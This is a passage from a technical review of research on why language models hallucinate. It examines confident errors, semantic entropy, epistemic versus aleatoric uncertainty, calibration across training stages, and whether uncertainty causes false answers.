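They also tested whether the right answer was still available inside the model. They averaged its internal state over right answers and over hallucinations, then added the difference between the two averages to its state as it answered. This technique, called steering, gives the model no new facts. On TriviaQA, it restored the right answer for 13% to 21% of the hallucinations on known questions, but produced a right answer for only 5% to 7% of the questions the model had failed on all six attempts. The known questions do seem to differ from those the model always failed,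 though steering left most of the errors on them uncorrected.

*HACK* acknowledges as its main limitation that the researchers induced the hallucinations. Errors in ordinary conversation may have other triggers, and this design can't show how many of those errors models make with certainty.

### How certain the certain answers are

With the realistic preambles, *HACK* found that 9% to 43% of the hallucinations on known questions were above the threshold. For Mistral, the percentage depended heavily on the measure.

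| Measure of certainty | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, instruction-tuned | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6 | 22.4 | 39.6 | 28.7 |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 18.1 | 21.8 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 31.2 |

Instruction tuning raised the share of certain hallucinations on both question sets when certainty was measured by semantic entropy, the measure closest to the Linz hypothesis, but lowered it on Natural Questions under either token measure. The drop is compatible with the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 described above because the threshold is recalculated for each model, so a model that becomes more certain of everything gets a higher threshold.

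The threshold is the level of certainty that best separates right answers from wrong ones, so answers above it can still be fairly uncertain. Some examples of "certain" hallucinations in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* have first-token probabilities of only 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49. If the separation is imperfect, some errors will usually fall above the threshold. The percentages therefore show that right and wrong answers overlap in certainty, but not that models are nearly sure of a third of their errors. However, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* also plots the results at every threshold, and some hallucinations remain even at very high ones.

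First-token probability is also a crude measure of certainty about meaning. KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D begin with the same letters, so a model that gives the two answers similar probabilities could still be almost sure of its first token. The researchers defend the measure by arguing that later tokens tend to have high probabilities whether or not the answer is right. But they found that high-certainty hallucinations begin with shorter tokens, which they could not explain. Shorter tokens may be compatible with more answers, in which case some of this certainty would be about an answer's spelling rather than its meaning.

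A low probability can also make a model look less certain than it is. The example with a probability of 0.31 had a semantic entropy of 0, so the model apparently varied its wording but not its meaning. Semantic entropy avoids both problems and still classifies a sizeable minority of hallucinations as certain. But with only ten samples, it can miss some of the variation in meaning.

Some of the "hallucinations" may not be wrong. Asked about the measure of the number of different species in an area, Gemma answered "species richness", with a probability of 0.31. The dataset's answer is "biodiversity", but "species richness" is the ecologists' term for exactly that number. Another question asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The dataset's answer is June Lockhart, from the original series, and the model named Molly Parker, who played the part in the 2018 remake. So two of the six examples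 the paper prints are doubtful. Correct answers mislabeled as hallucinations are likely to have high certainty, so even a few could inflate the share of hallucinations counted as certain. In *HACK*, the researchers checked 40 random hallucinations by hand and found only one that was essentially correct. But they were checking whether the match with the dataset's answer was too strict, and may not have looked for alternative answers.

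### Methods that miss certain hallucinations

A model that abstains only when its certainty is low will still produce the hallucinations it is certain about. Simhi and colleagues tested this approach, measuring certainty by first-token probability, the average improbability of ten sampled answers, and the number of different strings among those answers. All three measures left a notable share of hallucinations in place, and counting strings did worst.

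*HACK* measures the share of certain hallucinations on known questions that a method catches. Certainty-based methods did much worse on this measure than on hallucinations in general, which was almost inevitable given how the researchers chose the cases. Prompting methods, including prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer, did worst of all. Their poor results are more informative because the selection of cases did not guarantee them.

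Probes that read the model's internal state did best and lost little accuracy on the certain cases. When 65% of the hallucinations used in training were certain ones, a probe improved on existing methods by 1 to 5 percentage points. Simhi and colleagues report a similar advantage for a probe in the November 2025 version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. So the internal state contains some sign of the error even when the output distribution doesn't. That sign could be hidden uncertainty, but the researchers trained the probe on labels of right and wrong, so it could also be detecting something else that goes along with error.

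### Falsehoods the model has learned

Both studies count an error as a hallucination only if the model first answers the plain question correctly, so every hallucination they report changes with the preamble. A defender of the uncertainty hypothesis could also reply that these errors are arbitrary, because arbitrary errors change with irrelevant details and a remark about a school project is surely irrelevant. On that view, the uncertainty appears as variation across prompts instead of across samples from one prompt. This reply stretches the hypothesis, which is about what the model will generate next from a given text. It also can't explain errors that the model makes however the question is put, which both studies exclude by requiring the model to know the answer.

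In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) took all of a model's wrong answers and picked out those with more confidence than the model's average right answer. They call these errors delusions, though "high-belief errors" describes them without the comparison to psychiatry. Such errors can come from learned falsehoods or other causes, so they also trained models on questions about fictional entities, where nothing learned earlier could interfere.

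The trained models made more high-belief errors when more of their training answers were false, but the effect depended on how the false answers were distributed. High-belief errors rose quickly when the same wrong answer kept appearing, and rose more slowly or even fell when the false answers were scattered over many wrong answers. Prediction training should produce this pattern, because a model whose data give one wrong birthplace for a composer a hundred times will learn that birthplace with confidence, while one whose data give a hundred different birthplaces will spread its probability among them.

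High-belief errors also appeared when the training data contained no false answers. On average, the training data contained 27 examples that paired a similar question with the same answer as each of these errors. When Xu and colleagues removed the most similar examples and retrained the model, wrong answers fell from 6.8% to 3.8%, and the share of wrong answers that were high-belief fell from 9.9% to 3.8%. So even without a widespread misconception to learn from, a model can become certain of a falsehood by reusing the correct answer to a similar question.

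Common misconceptions also don't seem to explain most consistent errors in ordinary models. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. If misconceptions were the main source, models trained on much of the same web text should share more errors. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama model is five times larger and may have learned more of the right answers. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes, but did not test either.

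Models make different errors, so one model can help find another's. Tan and colleagues fed each answer to a second model and combined a probe of the second model's internal state with a probe of the original model. This raised AUROC on consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Xu and colleagues had other models vote on each answer and withheld answers that too few models supported. Requiring support from just one other model out of three removed 41% of Llama-3.1-8B's high-belief errors and 65% of its other errors, but lowered accuracy from 69% to 59%.

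Retrieval worked better. With 20 relevant passages for each question, the same model's accuracy rose to 88%, and its high-belief errors fell by 65%, close to the 68% fall in its other errors. High-belief errors had been harder to correct by other means. The models tended to stand by them when asked to reconsider, and continued to give them more often than other errors after being trained to reply "I don't know". Models therefore seem more likely to give up a confident answer when shown contrary evidence than when asked to think again.

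### Larger models

Larger models make fewer errors, but the consistent errors that Tan and colleagues counted did not become rarer with size. However, their consistency test is easier to pass than it sounds because they sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Suppose a model gives a one-token wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and a single alternative 0.2. At that temperature, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all 15 samples agree on it about 40% of the time. At a temperature of 1, they would do so only 3.5% of the time. Some of the consistent errors in large models may therefore come from moderately spread-out distributions.

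Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on TriviaQA. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that had high belief, as measured by the answer's probability and by agreement among samples.

| Model | Wrong answers | High-belief share, by probability | High-belief share, by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.7% | 23.4% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8% | 25.5% | 20.1% |
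| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.4% | 32.2% | 53.2% |

The share of errors that were high-belief rose with model size in every pair. High-belief errors as a percentage of all answers usually fell (from 8.3% to 5.8% for Qwen when belief was measured by probability), but for Llama they rose from 5.8% to 9.2% when it was measured by agreement. On Natural Questions, the high-belief share of errors rose in three of the four comparisons and fell for Qwen when measured by agreement. The results were erratic when models stated their confidence in words. For example, the high-belief share of Qwen's errors on TriviaQA was about 77% at 7 billion parameters and 29% at 72 billion.

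These shares also depend on a threshold set at each model's average confidence on its correct answers, which may differ between larger and smaller models. The two Llama models come from different releases, so differences in training may account for part of the change.

The share of hallucinations made with certainty could plausibly rise as models grow, because a larger model learns more facts and so guesses on fewer questions, but this doesn't correct the facts it has learned wrongly. Geva Pipek (2026), in *Position*, argues that most gains in factual accuracy have come from storing more facts, and not from better distinguishing what a model knows from what it doesn't. She notes that frontier models without outside tools still hallucinate on simple factual questions. If she is right, models can keep making fewer errors without the remaining ones becoming any easier to recognise. The experiments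 on hallucinations made with certainty have mostly used open models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the trend continues in newer or larger models.

### Which readings survive

The claim that uncertainty causes all hallucinations is false if "uncertainty" means uncertainty in the model's own distribution over meanings. Many counterexamples remain even after a generous allowance for bad labels and crude measures, including the hydrochloric acid answer. Others come from the models trained on concentrated false answers, where the training is known to have caused the certainty.

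A defender of the hypothesis could still appeal to epistemic uncertainty in Xiao and Wang's sense, which appears when several models disagree. Qwen and Llama share few of their consistent errors, which resembles Xiao and Wang's example of three models that each give a different token a probability of 0.98. But Xiao and Wang compared copies trained on the same data for the same task, while Qwen and Llama differ in data, size and design. A version of the hypothesis based on disagreement between models might still hold, but it would no longer be about whether the model producing the text is uncertain.

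The claim that uncertainty causes *nearly* all hallucinations is also hard to defend, because 9% to 43% of one kind, and often a fifth or more of all wrong answers, count as certain. The claim that uncertainty is the main cause is easier to defend. In *HACK*, most hallucinations on known questions fell below the certainty threshold for every model and measure. Hallucinations on known questions are also much rarer than those on unknown ones. Mistral-7B failed all six attempts on 32% of TriviaQA questions, while the realistic preambles turned right answers wrong on only about 3% of all questions. But 53% of Llama-3.3-70B's errors on TriviaQA were high-belief by agreement, so uncertainty may not be the main cause for some models.

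Hallucinations made with certainty don't refute the claim that uncertainty predicts hallucination. At every certainty threshold that Simhi and colleagues plotted, right answers were more likely than hallucinations to be above the threshold, even though many right answers had low certainty. Nor are these hallucinations counterexamples to the claim that uncertainty causes arbitrary errors.

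## Does the spread of sampled answers show what a model does not know?

Semantic entropy, the usual measure of how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, is a sign of missing knowledge only if the answers differ because the model has not learned the fact. Xiao and Wang found that epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from missing knowledge, was a better sign of hallucination than aleatoric uncertainty. But Aichberger and colleagues classify semantic entropy as aleatoric. If both are right, semantic entropy measures the kind of uncertainty that is less useful for detecting hallucinations.

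### What each definition compares

Xiao and Wang compare several models trained for the same task. If pₘ is the distribution of model *m*, p̄ is the average of all these distributions and *H* is entropy, then

H(p̄) = mean H(pₘ) + [H(p̄) − mean H(pₘ)]

The left side is the total uncertainty. The mean entropy of the individual models is the aleatoric part, and the bracketed term is the epistemic part, which is 0 when all the models agree. For the three models that each put probability 0.98 on a different token, the aleatoric part was 0.11 nats and the epistemic part was 0.99 nats.

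Aichberger and colleagues start from one particular model and compare it with others that the same training data could have produced:

E[CE(p(c | x, w), p(c | x, w̃))] = H(p(c | x, w)) + E[KL(p(c | x, w) ‖ p(c | x, w̃))]

Here *x* is the question, *c* is a meaning cluster, and *w* stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The symbol w̃ stands for a different set of weights that would also fit the training data, and E is the average over all such sets, each counted in proportion to its probability given the data. The cross-entropy CE(p, q) is −Σ p ln q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) is Σ p ln(p/q), which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

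The first term on the right is semantic entropy. It contains only *w*, so it doesn't measure disagreement with other possible models, which is why the Linz group calls it aleatoric. For any one of the three models in the example, the aleatoric term is again 0.11 nats. The epistemic term is 2.96 nats if the three models are equally probable. It is larger than Xiao and Wang's 0.99 because this divergence rises sharply when another model assigns an answer a very low probability.

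The epistemic term is hard to compute because it requires averaging over the possible weights w̃. Xiao and Wang could approximate this average by training several copies of a small captioning network. But training even a few copies of a model with billions of weights is very expensive, and a few copies would represent the possible weights poorly. Aichberger and colleagues leave estimating the epistemic term to future work.

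A third definition removes much of the conflict. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, compare the model with the truth instead of with other models:

CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

In this formula, *p* is the model's distribution over meanings and *p*\* is the true distribution of answers. The aleatoric part is now the entropy of *p*\*, and the epistemic part is how far *p* is from *p*\*. If a question has only one right answer, the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is −ln *p*(right answer). The sotorasib model gives the right target a probability of 0.45, so its epistemic uncertainty is 0.80 nats. The Linz group would call the same model's 0.69 nats of semantic entropy aleatoric. Semantic entropy can therefore indicate missing knowledge even when it is labelled aleatoric, at least on questions with one right answer.

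### Why spread works when one answer is right

Tomov and colleagues prove that high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty when there is one right answer. This is the earlier lower bound on the error rate, expressed in different units. In the example of five meanings, the most probable meaning had a probability of 0.30, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln 0.30, or 1.20 nats.

Low entropy comes with a weaker guarantee:

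Pr(EU ≤ −ln γ | H ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L / [−ln(1 − γ) × Pr(H ≤ δ)]

EU is the epistemic uncertainty, and δ is the cutoff below which entropy counts as low. γ is a lower bound on the probability of the model's most likely answer when entropy is below δ. *L* is the model's average loss, the mean of −ln p(right answer) over all questions. With a cutoff of 0.2 nats, γ is about 0.95. Suppose half the questions fall below that cutoff. If *L* is 0.3, the most likely answer is right on at least 80% of those questions. If *L* is 1.5, the guaranteed minimum is 0%.

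Low entropy is therefore a reliable sign of a correct answer only in a model that already gives most right answers a high probability. The theorem also allows for confident hallucinations, which are rare in a well-informed model but can be common in a poorly informed one. Even a good model is poorly informed on a benchmark of deliberately obscure questions.

### Meanings that ten samples miss

These results concern the model's full distribution, but researchers see only a few samples from it, so a model can look more certain than it is. If a meaning has a probability of 0.1, ten samples will miss it about 35% of the time. If its probability is 0.05, they will miss it about 60% of the time.

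The Linz group's method, Semantically Diverse Language Generation (SDLG), searches for alternative meanings instead of waiting for them to turn up. The model first writes one answer. The software gives this answer twice to an entailment model, a program that predicts whether one text implies or contradicts another. Since the two texts are identical, the prediction is entailment. The software then calculates how the representation of each token would have to change to turn the prediction into contradiction, and scores every possible replacement of one token by another in three ways:

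- The attribution score measures how much the original token matters to the meaning. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", "Einstein" matters more than "proposed".
- The substitution score measures how far the replacement would push the sentence towards contradiction. Replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes the claim, while replacing "proposed" with "introduced" does not.
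- The importance score is the probability that the language model itself gives the replacement at that point, which keeps out absurd alternatives.

SDLG ranks the possible token replacements by the average of their three scores and makes the top-ranked one. It then deletes everything after the new token and has the model finish the sentence. To generate the next alternative, it repeats the process with the next replacement in the ranking.

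Forcing unusual answers would exaggerate the spread. SDLG corrects for this with importance sampling, which reduces an answer's weight in proportion to how much more often the search produces it than ordinary sampling would. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, the weight equals the probability the model gave the forced token. If the model gave "Schweitzer" a probability of 0.02, the answer that follows counts as one fiftieth of an ordinary sample.

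Aichberger and colleagues tested SDLG on four OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC across these models. The original formula is the 2023 one that weights all clusters equally.

| Question set | Ordinary sampling, original formula | Ordinary sampling, corrected formula | SDLG, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.405 to 0.512 | 0.781 to 0.896 | 0.881 to 0.956 |
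| CoQA | 0.717 to 0.745 | 0.744 to 0.767 | 0.744 to 0.768 |
| TriviaQA | 0.781 to 0.824 | 0.804 to 0.838 | 0.809 to 0.845 |

On TruthfulQA, most of the improvement came from correcting the formula, although SDLG added a good deal. On TriviaQA, SDLG added less than 0.01 to AUROC for every model. On CoQA, where the models had a passage to read, SDLG had found 74% more meanings than ordinary sampling by the tenth answer, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.005 in either direction. Missing meanings were evidently not the main reason semantic entropy failed to detect errors on these questions.

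The TruthfulQA scores are puzzling. People often answer its questions with a misconception, and a model that has learned the misconception should repeat it without much variation. The grading may explain part of the result. An answer passed only if its word overlap with a true reference exceeded its overlap with a false one by 0.5, so a true answer worded much like the misconception would fail.

SDLG also needed at least 15% to 33% less computation than ordinary sampling, depending on the question set, because it reuses the beginning of the first answer.

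The alternative to searching for missing meanings is to estimate their total probability. By the Good-Turing reasoning, this is the share of samples whose meaning appeared only once, or 10% for the invented sotorasib sample. One more unique answer would have doubled it. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, call such estimates fragile and propose a correction:

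ln(M′/(1 − M′)) = [α/(1 + α)] × ln(M/(1 − M)), with α = 100e^(−F)

*M* is the Good-Turing estimate, *M′* is the corrected estimate, and *F* is the share of the observed probability that belongs to meanings seen once. A larger *F* moves the estimate further towards 0.5, the most neutral value. But the correction is small, because *F* lies between 0 and 1, which keeps the factor in square brackets between 0.97 and 0.99.

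Their one example with a language model repeats the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" 15 times. The answers have six meanings, three of which appear once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 0.20. The correction raises it to 0.2037, against a "true" value of 0.21 that the researchers assumed rather than measured. Their assumed probabilities also fit the sample badly. Saudi Arabia came up in eight of the 15 answers, which would happen less than 1% of the time if its probability were 0.22, as they assumed. The example shows how the formula works but does not test it. The other experiments used artificial distributions and word counts from Shakespeare and Google, and none measured hallucination.

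Corrections of this kind also fail where they would be most useful. The Good-Turing formula for the number of meanings divides by zero when every answer is different. *From Tokens to Semantics* notes that the combined estimate from McCabe and colleagues then uses only graded similarity.

Enough samples would solve all these problems by revealing the model's distribution over meanings. They would not reveal which of those meanings are right.

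### Questions with several right answers

Tomov and colleagues use two questions about diabetes to show that the same spread of answers can mean different things. Someone with type 1 diabetes lacks one hormone, insulin, so a model that divides its probability among three hormones has not learned which one is missing. Someone with type 2 diabetes might take metformin, a sulfonylurea or a DPP-4 inhibitor, so a model asked for a treatment may divide its probability among these three kinds of drug even if it has learned the answer perfectly.

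They prove that no score computed from the model's distribution alone can separate these cases. The proof compares two possible true distributions. One is identical to the model's, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0. The other puts all its probability on the answer to which the model assigns the lowest probability. With *K* possible answers, the model gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least ln K. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so any score derived from it is also the same, whether it is entropy, the number of meanings or graded similarity.

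Comparing several models does not remove the problem. If three copies of a model each put all their probability on a different drug, Xiao and Wang's epistemic term is 1.10 nats, its maximum for three options. But if doctors prescribe the three drugs equally often, the average of the copies equals the true distribution, and Tomov and colleagues count the epistemic uncertainty of that average as 0.

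To test this, Tomov and colleagues built two sets of questions, each question with a true distribution of answers. They estimated that distribution from how often the question and each answer occur together in text. For an essential component of the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. For a princess in *Frozen*, they were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna. On these questions, existing measures did little better than chance at identifying high epistemic uncertainty.

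However, a model can have high epistemic uncertainty in this sense without being likely to hallucinate. Suppose the three drugs have equal shares in the true distribution and a model names metformin 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Its epistemic uncertainty is 1.98 nats, although none of its answers is wrong. Similarly, a model can have learned that Elsa and Anna are both princesses without naming Elsa twice as often as Anna. The near-chance results are therefore strong evidence that spread fails to measure distance from a true distribution, but weaker evidence that it fails to predict falsehoods. When a question has several right answers, the main risk in using spread to detect falsehoods is a false alarm, in which the detector flags a model for choosing among those answers.

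Benchmarks can wrongly label valid answers as hallucinations. The University of Miami researchers accept Saudi Arabia as an answer to the question about an oil-producing ally but list Qatar as a hallucination, although the United States designated Qatar a major non-NATO ally in 2022. Users can resolve some ambiguous questions by adding a detail, such as which version of *Lost in Space* they mean when they ask who played the mother. Tomov and colleagues exclude such questions and study only those that remain ambiguous when fully specified.

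Yadkori and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, proposed a way to tell whether a model's answers vary because it has learned several right answers or because it has learned none, without using a second model. They put one of the model's own answers into the prompt as a possible answer, ask the question again, and see whether the distribution of answers changes. The distribution should change little if the model has learned several right answers and the prompt mentions one of them. If the model has learned none, mentioning an answer can make that answer much more likely.

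The mutual information between successive answers measures this change. Suppose a model's first answer is equally likely to be metformin or a sulfonylurea. If its second answer is still evenly split whichever came first, the mutual information is 0. If it repeats its first answer 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.37 nats. The semantic entropy of the first answer is 0.69 nats in both cases.

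The impossibility proof does not rule this test out, because the test uses both the distribution and its response to a new prompt. But the test assumes that what a prompt mentions will sway a model's answers when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and not otherwise. A model could copy from its prompt even when it has that knowledge. A model that gives a false answer with high probability could also keep giving it whatever the prompt mentions, and the test would wrongly count the model as knowing the answer.

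### What training does to the spread

Even on questions with one right answer, spread is a reliable guide to what a model does not know only if its size matches the model's chance of being wrong. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it does. The paper defines semantic confidence as the probability of the most probable meaning among the model's answers. A model is calibrated over meanings if, for example, that meaning is right on 70% of the questions where its probability is 70%.

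The Apple researchers ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning (chain of thought).

Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated in nearly every test without chain of thought. This held for large models and for those below a billion parameters, and it held on SimpleQA, whose questions were hard even for GPT-4o. Small models get more answers wrong, but their answers also spread more widely. These results are the best evidence that spread reflects missing knowledge, because the models' confidence was close to their actual accuracy, not just higher when accuracy was higher.

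Prediction training does not use meanings, so a model's calibration over them needs an explanation. Suppose a model gives its most probable meaning 70%, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that meaning to bring the total down to 60% would reduce the training penalty by about 0.02 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should make an improvement this simple. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce its penalty.

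But the model produces one token at a time, so it can make the adjustment only if it can predict, before the first token, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. That prediction is easy for a question about the capital of France but hard for one that needs a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues have not fully proved this part of the argument, but they tested it by training small add-ons to predict a model's final answers from the question alone. On school mathematics, the models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated.

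The argument gives no reason to expect calibration in two common situations:

| Condition | Why calibration may fail | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training on preferences or rewards | The training no longer minimises the prediction penalty | Many models were overconfident |
| Chain of thought | The model cannot predict its answer before it has reasoned | Poor calibration on mathematics, in either direction |

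Among three models descended from Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further on which of two answers people preferred, was much worse calibrated. Preference training doesn't use the prediction penalty that the original training and imitation training share. So the poorer calibration seems to come from the type of training, not from teaching a model to follow instructions.

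Chain of thought could also make a model look more ignorant than it was. On school mathematics, the most common final answer from base models was nearly always right, but its lead over other answers was often modest. If 60% of a model's solutions reach the right total and the rest go wrong in different ways, its semantic confidence is only 60%, even though taking the most common answer would almost always give the right result. The spread comes from slips in the working rather than a missing fact. Instruction-tuned models were also underconfident on school mathematics, but they were overconfident on harder, competition-style problems.

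Spread can still be useful when a model is miscalibrated, since an overconfident model can still spread its answers more widely when it is wrong. Plaut and colleagues (2025) found that the probabilities of miscalibrated chat models still predicted correctness on multiple-choice questions. But the same cutoff may not suit every model, because an entropy of 0.3 nats may indicate a small risk of error in a base model and a large one in the chat model made from it.

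Calibration is also an average over a set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, where the test counts popular falsehoods from the training text as wrong. The chain-of-thought results come from asking ordinary models to show their working. Models trained with rewards to reason at length combine both conditions in the table, so the results for base models are a poor guide to them.

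### Attempts to measure the epistemic part

A direct measure of epistemic uncertainty would avoid some of these problems. *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to approximate one without training more models, for tasks that the prompt defines by examples. In one such task, the prompt contains news items labelled World, Sports, Business or Science, followed by an unlabelled item about British canoeists. Llama-2-7B labelled it "Sports" in 18 of 24 attempts. The other six answers, three of them "Olympics", count as hallucinations because the examples make them improbable.

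Their estimate, the posterior hallucination rate, comes from letting the model invent further examples:

1. The model extends the prompt with many imagined items and labels.
2. It labels the real item again with the extended prompt, which shows which labels are probable if the imagined examples define the task.
3. The software draws new labels from the original prompt and counts how many would be improbable under the extended one.
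4. It repeats all this with new imagined examples and averages the counts.

If the original examples make the task clear, every set of imagined examples should define the same task, and few labels will look improbable. If the task is unclear, one set may define it as naming a broad topic and another as naming an event, so labels that fit one set will not fit the other. Using imagined examples means averaging over other possible tasks instead of other possible models.

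In a synthetic test with a known answer, the estimate was close to the true rate when the prompt contained few examples, but too low when it contained many. On language tasks, it also predicted the error rates of Llama-2 and Gemma-2 models, though less well when the model did no better than random guessing. The method assumes that the model uses examples as ideal statistical reasoning would, and Jesson and colleagues cite work by Falck and colleagues in which this assumption fails. The method measures uncertainty about which task the prompt defines, so it does not obviously apply to a plain question such as what sotorasib targets.

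In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) of the Miami group look for uncertainty in the probabilities themselves. Using mathematics from quantum physics, they represent the probabilities of ten sampled answers as a wave and calculate how much a small disturbance would change it. They move unstable probabilities towards the least committal value and leave stable ones nearly unchanged. They then group the answers by meaning and compute a different entropy, −ln Σ p². For the sotorasib shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this gives 0.78 nats, compared with 0.90 for the usual formula.

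In 116 experiments on models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, this score beat semantic entropy and other common measures more often than not. But Vipulanandan and colleagues say it captures aleatoric uncertainty, and that description fits because the disturbance acts on the probabilities that one set of weights produced, not on the weights. The score contains no information about the truth beyond those probabilities, so it can't distinguish a model with several right answers from one with several guesses.

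Wouter Edeling, of the Dutch research institute CWI, and Peter Coveney, of University College London, come closest to the Linz group's epistemic term because they work with the weights directly. In *How Science Works*, Highfield (2026), who has written with Coveney, describes their October 2026 preprint as a way to estimate how uncertainty in a trained network's weights affects some of its predictions, without first finding out which weights matter most. Highfield adds that nobody has yet shown that the method detects hallucinations in a chatbot.

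Their earlier work shows why finding the important weights is hard. They and their colleagues examined CovidSim, a pandemic simulation with 940 parameters. Standard methods can vary about ten parameters at once, so they chose 60 with the help of experts and found that 19 of them dominated the predictions. They could make an informed choice because each parameter stands for something, such as the delay before a patient isolates, but the billions of weights in a language model have no such labels.

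Another option is to use models that already exist. MIT News describes a method that adds a comparison with other developers' models, because repeating a prompt measures only a model's confidence in itself. According to Digital Watch's *MIT develops method to detect overconfident AI*, the combined score did better than the individual measures on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and mathematics. This fits the finding that Qwen and Llama models share few of their consistent errors. But models from different companies are not samples of the weights that one set of training data could have produced. They may give the same false answer because it appears in all their training data, or disagree because one of them is weaker.

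### A test of spread as a measure of knowledge

Most of these experiments compare spread with whether an answer is right, which is not quite the same as whether the model has learned the fact. A direct test would control what the model learns. Researchers could teach a current post-trained model a random half of a few thousand facts that appear nowhere in its training data. They would sample several hundred answers to each question before and after this training, so that the result could not be explained by a small sample missing some of the meanings the model can produce. Some questions should have one right answer and others a known number of right answers, *m*.

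Spread would be a fair measure of missing knowledge if semantic entropy were high on nearly all the questions before the model was taught, and fell only on those whose answers it had learned. On questions with *m* right answers, entropy should fall to ln *m* or below, but need not reach 0. If the model instead repeated the same wrong answer each time it was asked an untaught question, and did this for many such questions, low spread could not show that it had learned anything.

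## Does uncertainty cause the false statement or only accompany it?

A hallucination detector works as long as uncertainty and falsehood tend to occur together. The Linz group claims more than this, since it calls predictive uncertainty a cause of hallucination. But a correlation between spread and error fits at least three causal pictures:

- Chain: missing knowledge spreads the model's probability over several meanings, and the spread leads to the false statement.
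- Fork: missing knowledge leads to the spread and, separately, to the false statement.
- False familiarity: the model treats a question as one it can answer although it lacks the fact, and gives a false answer with little spread.

The Linz hypothesis is the chain picture. The three pictures predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Intervention | Chain | Fork | False familiarity |
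|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the missing fact | Spread and errors fall | Spread and errors fall | Errors fall, spread was already low |
| Narrow the spread without adding facts | Errors fall | Errors stay the same | Errors stay the same |
| Strengthen the sense of familiarity without adding facts | Errors stay the same | Errors stay the same | Errors rise |

Supplying the fact is the easiest experiment, but it can't distinguish the chain from the fork. Only narrowing the spread can do that.

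For single short answers, a thought experiment strongly suggests that spread in a model's answers accompanies its errors but does not cause them. Suppose a model gives the right drug target a probability of 0.4 and six wrong ones 0.1 each. Its semantic entropy is 1.75 nats, and 60% of its sampled answers are wrong. Suppose software then draws one answer from this distribution and alters the model so that it always gives that answer. If the software did this for a thousand such questions, the model would have no spread on any of them but would still be wrong on about 600. The error rate depends only on the probability of the right answer, and removing all the spread need not change that probability on average.

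A defender of the chain therefore needs a more specific claim. One option is that spread causes errors through random sampling. In the example, greedy decoding would always choose the right target, so every error comes from sampling a wide distribution. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) found that Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, listed fewer correct facts and more false ones at higher sampling temperatures. But the models tested also listed many false facts under greedy decoding, so sampling can explain only part of the problem. Two other options are that an internal state of uncertainty changes what a model does, and that an uncertain choice early in an answer leads to false text later on.

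### Reading uncertainty before the answer

If uncertainty causes a false answer, it must be present before the model answers. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) looked for uncertainty in the hidden state, the list of numbers that a model computes at each token. For each question, they sampled ten answers, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the hidden state of a single answer. Training the probe doesn't require knowing which answers are right.

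The probes applied to the hidden state near the end of a short answer distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They did only slightly worse at the last token of the question, before the model had produced anything. The models had between 3.8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

This timing shows that the wrong answer did not create the uncertainty, but it shows little else. A model's weights and hidden states fix its distribution over answers, so information about the spread of answers had to be present before the first token. The finding is that a linear classifier can detect it. A probe can also score well just by recognising the type of question. Probes on Llama-2-7B scored very high on biomedical questions, even in the early layers, probably because many of these questions allow only "yes" or "no" and so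 tend to have low semantic entropy.

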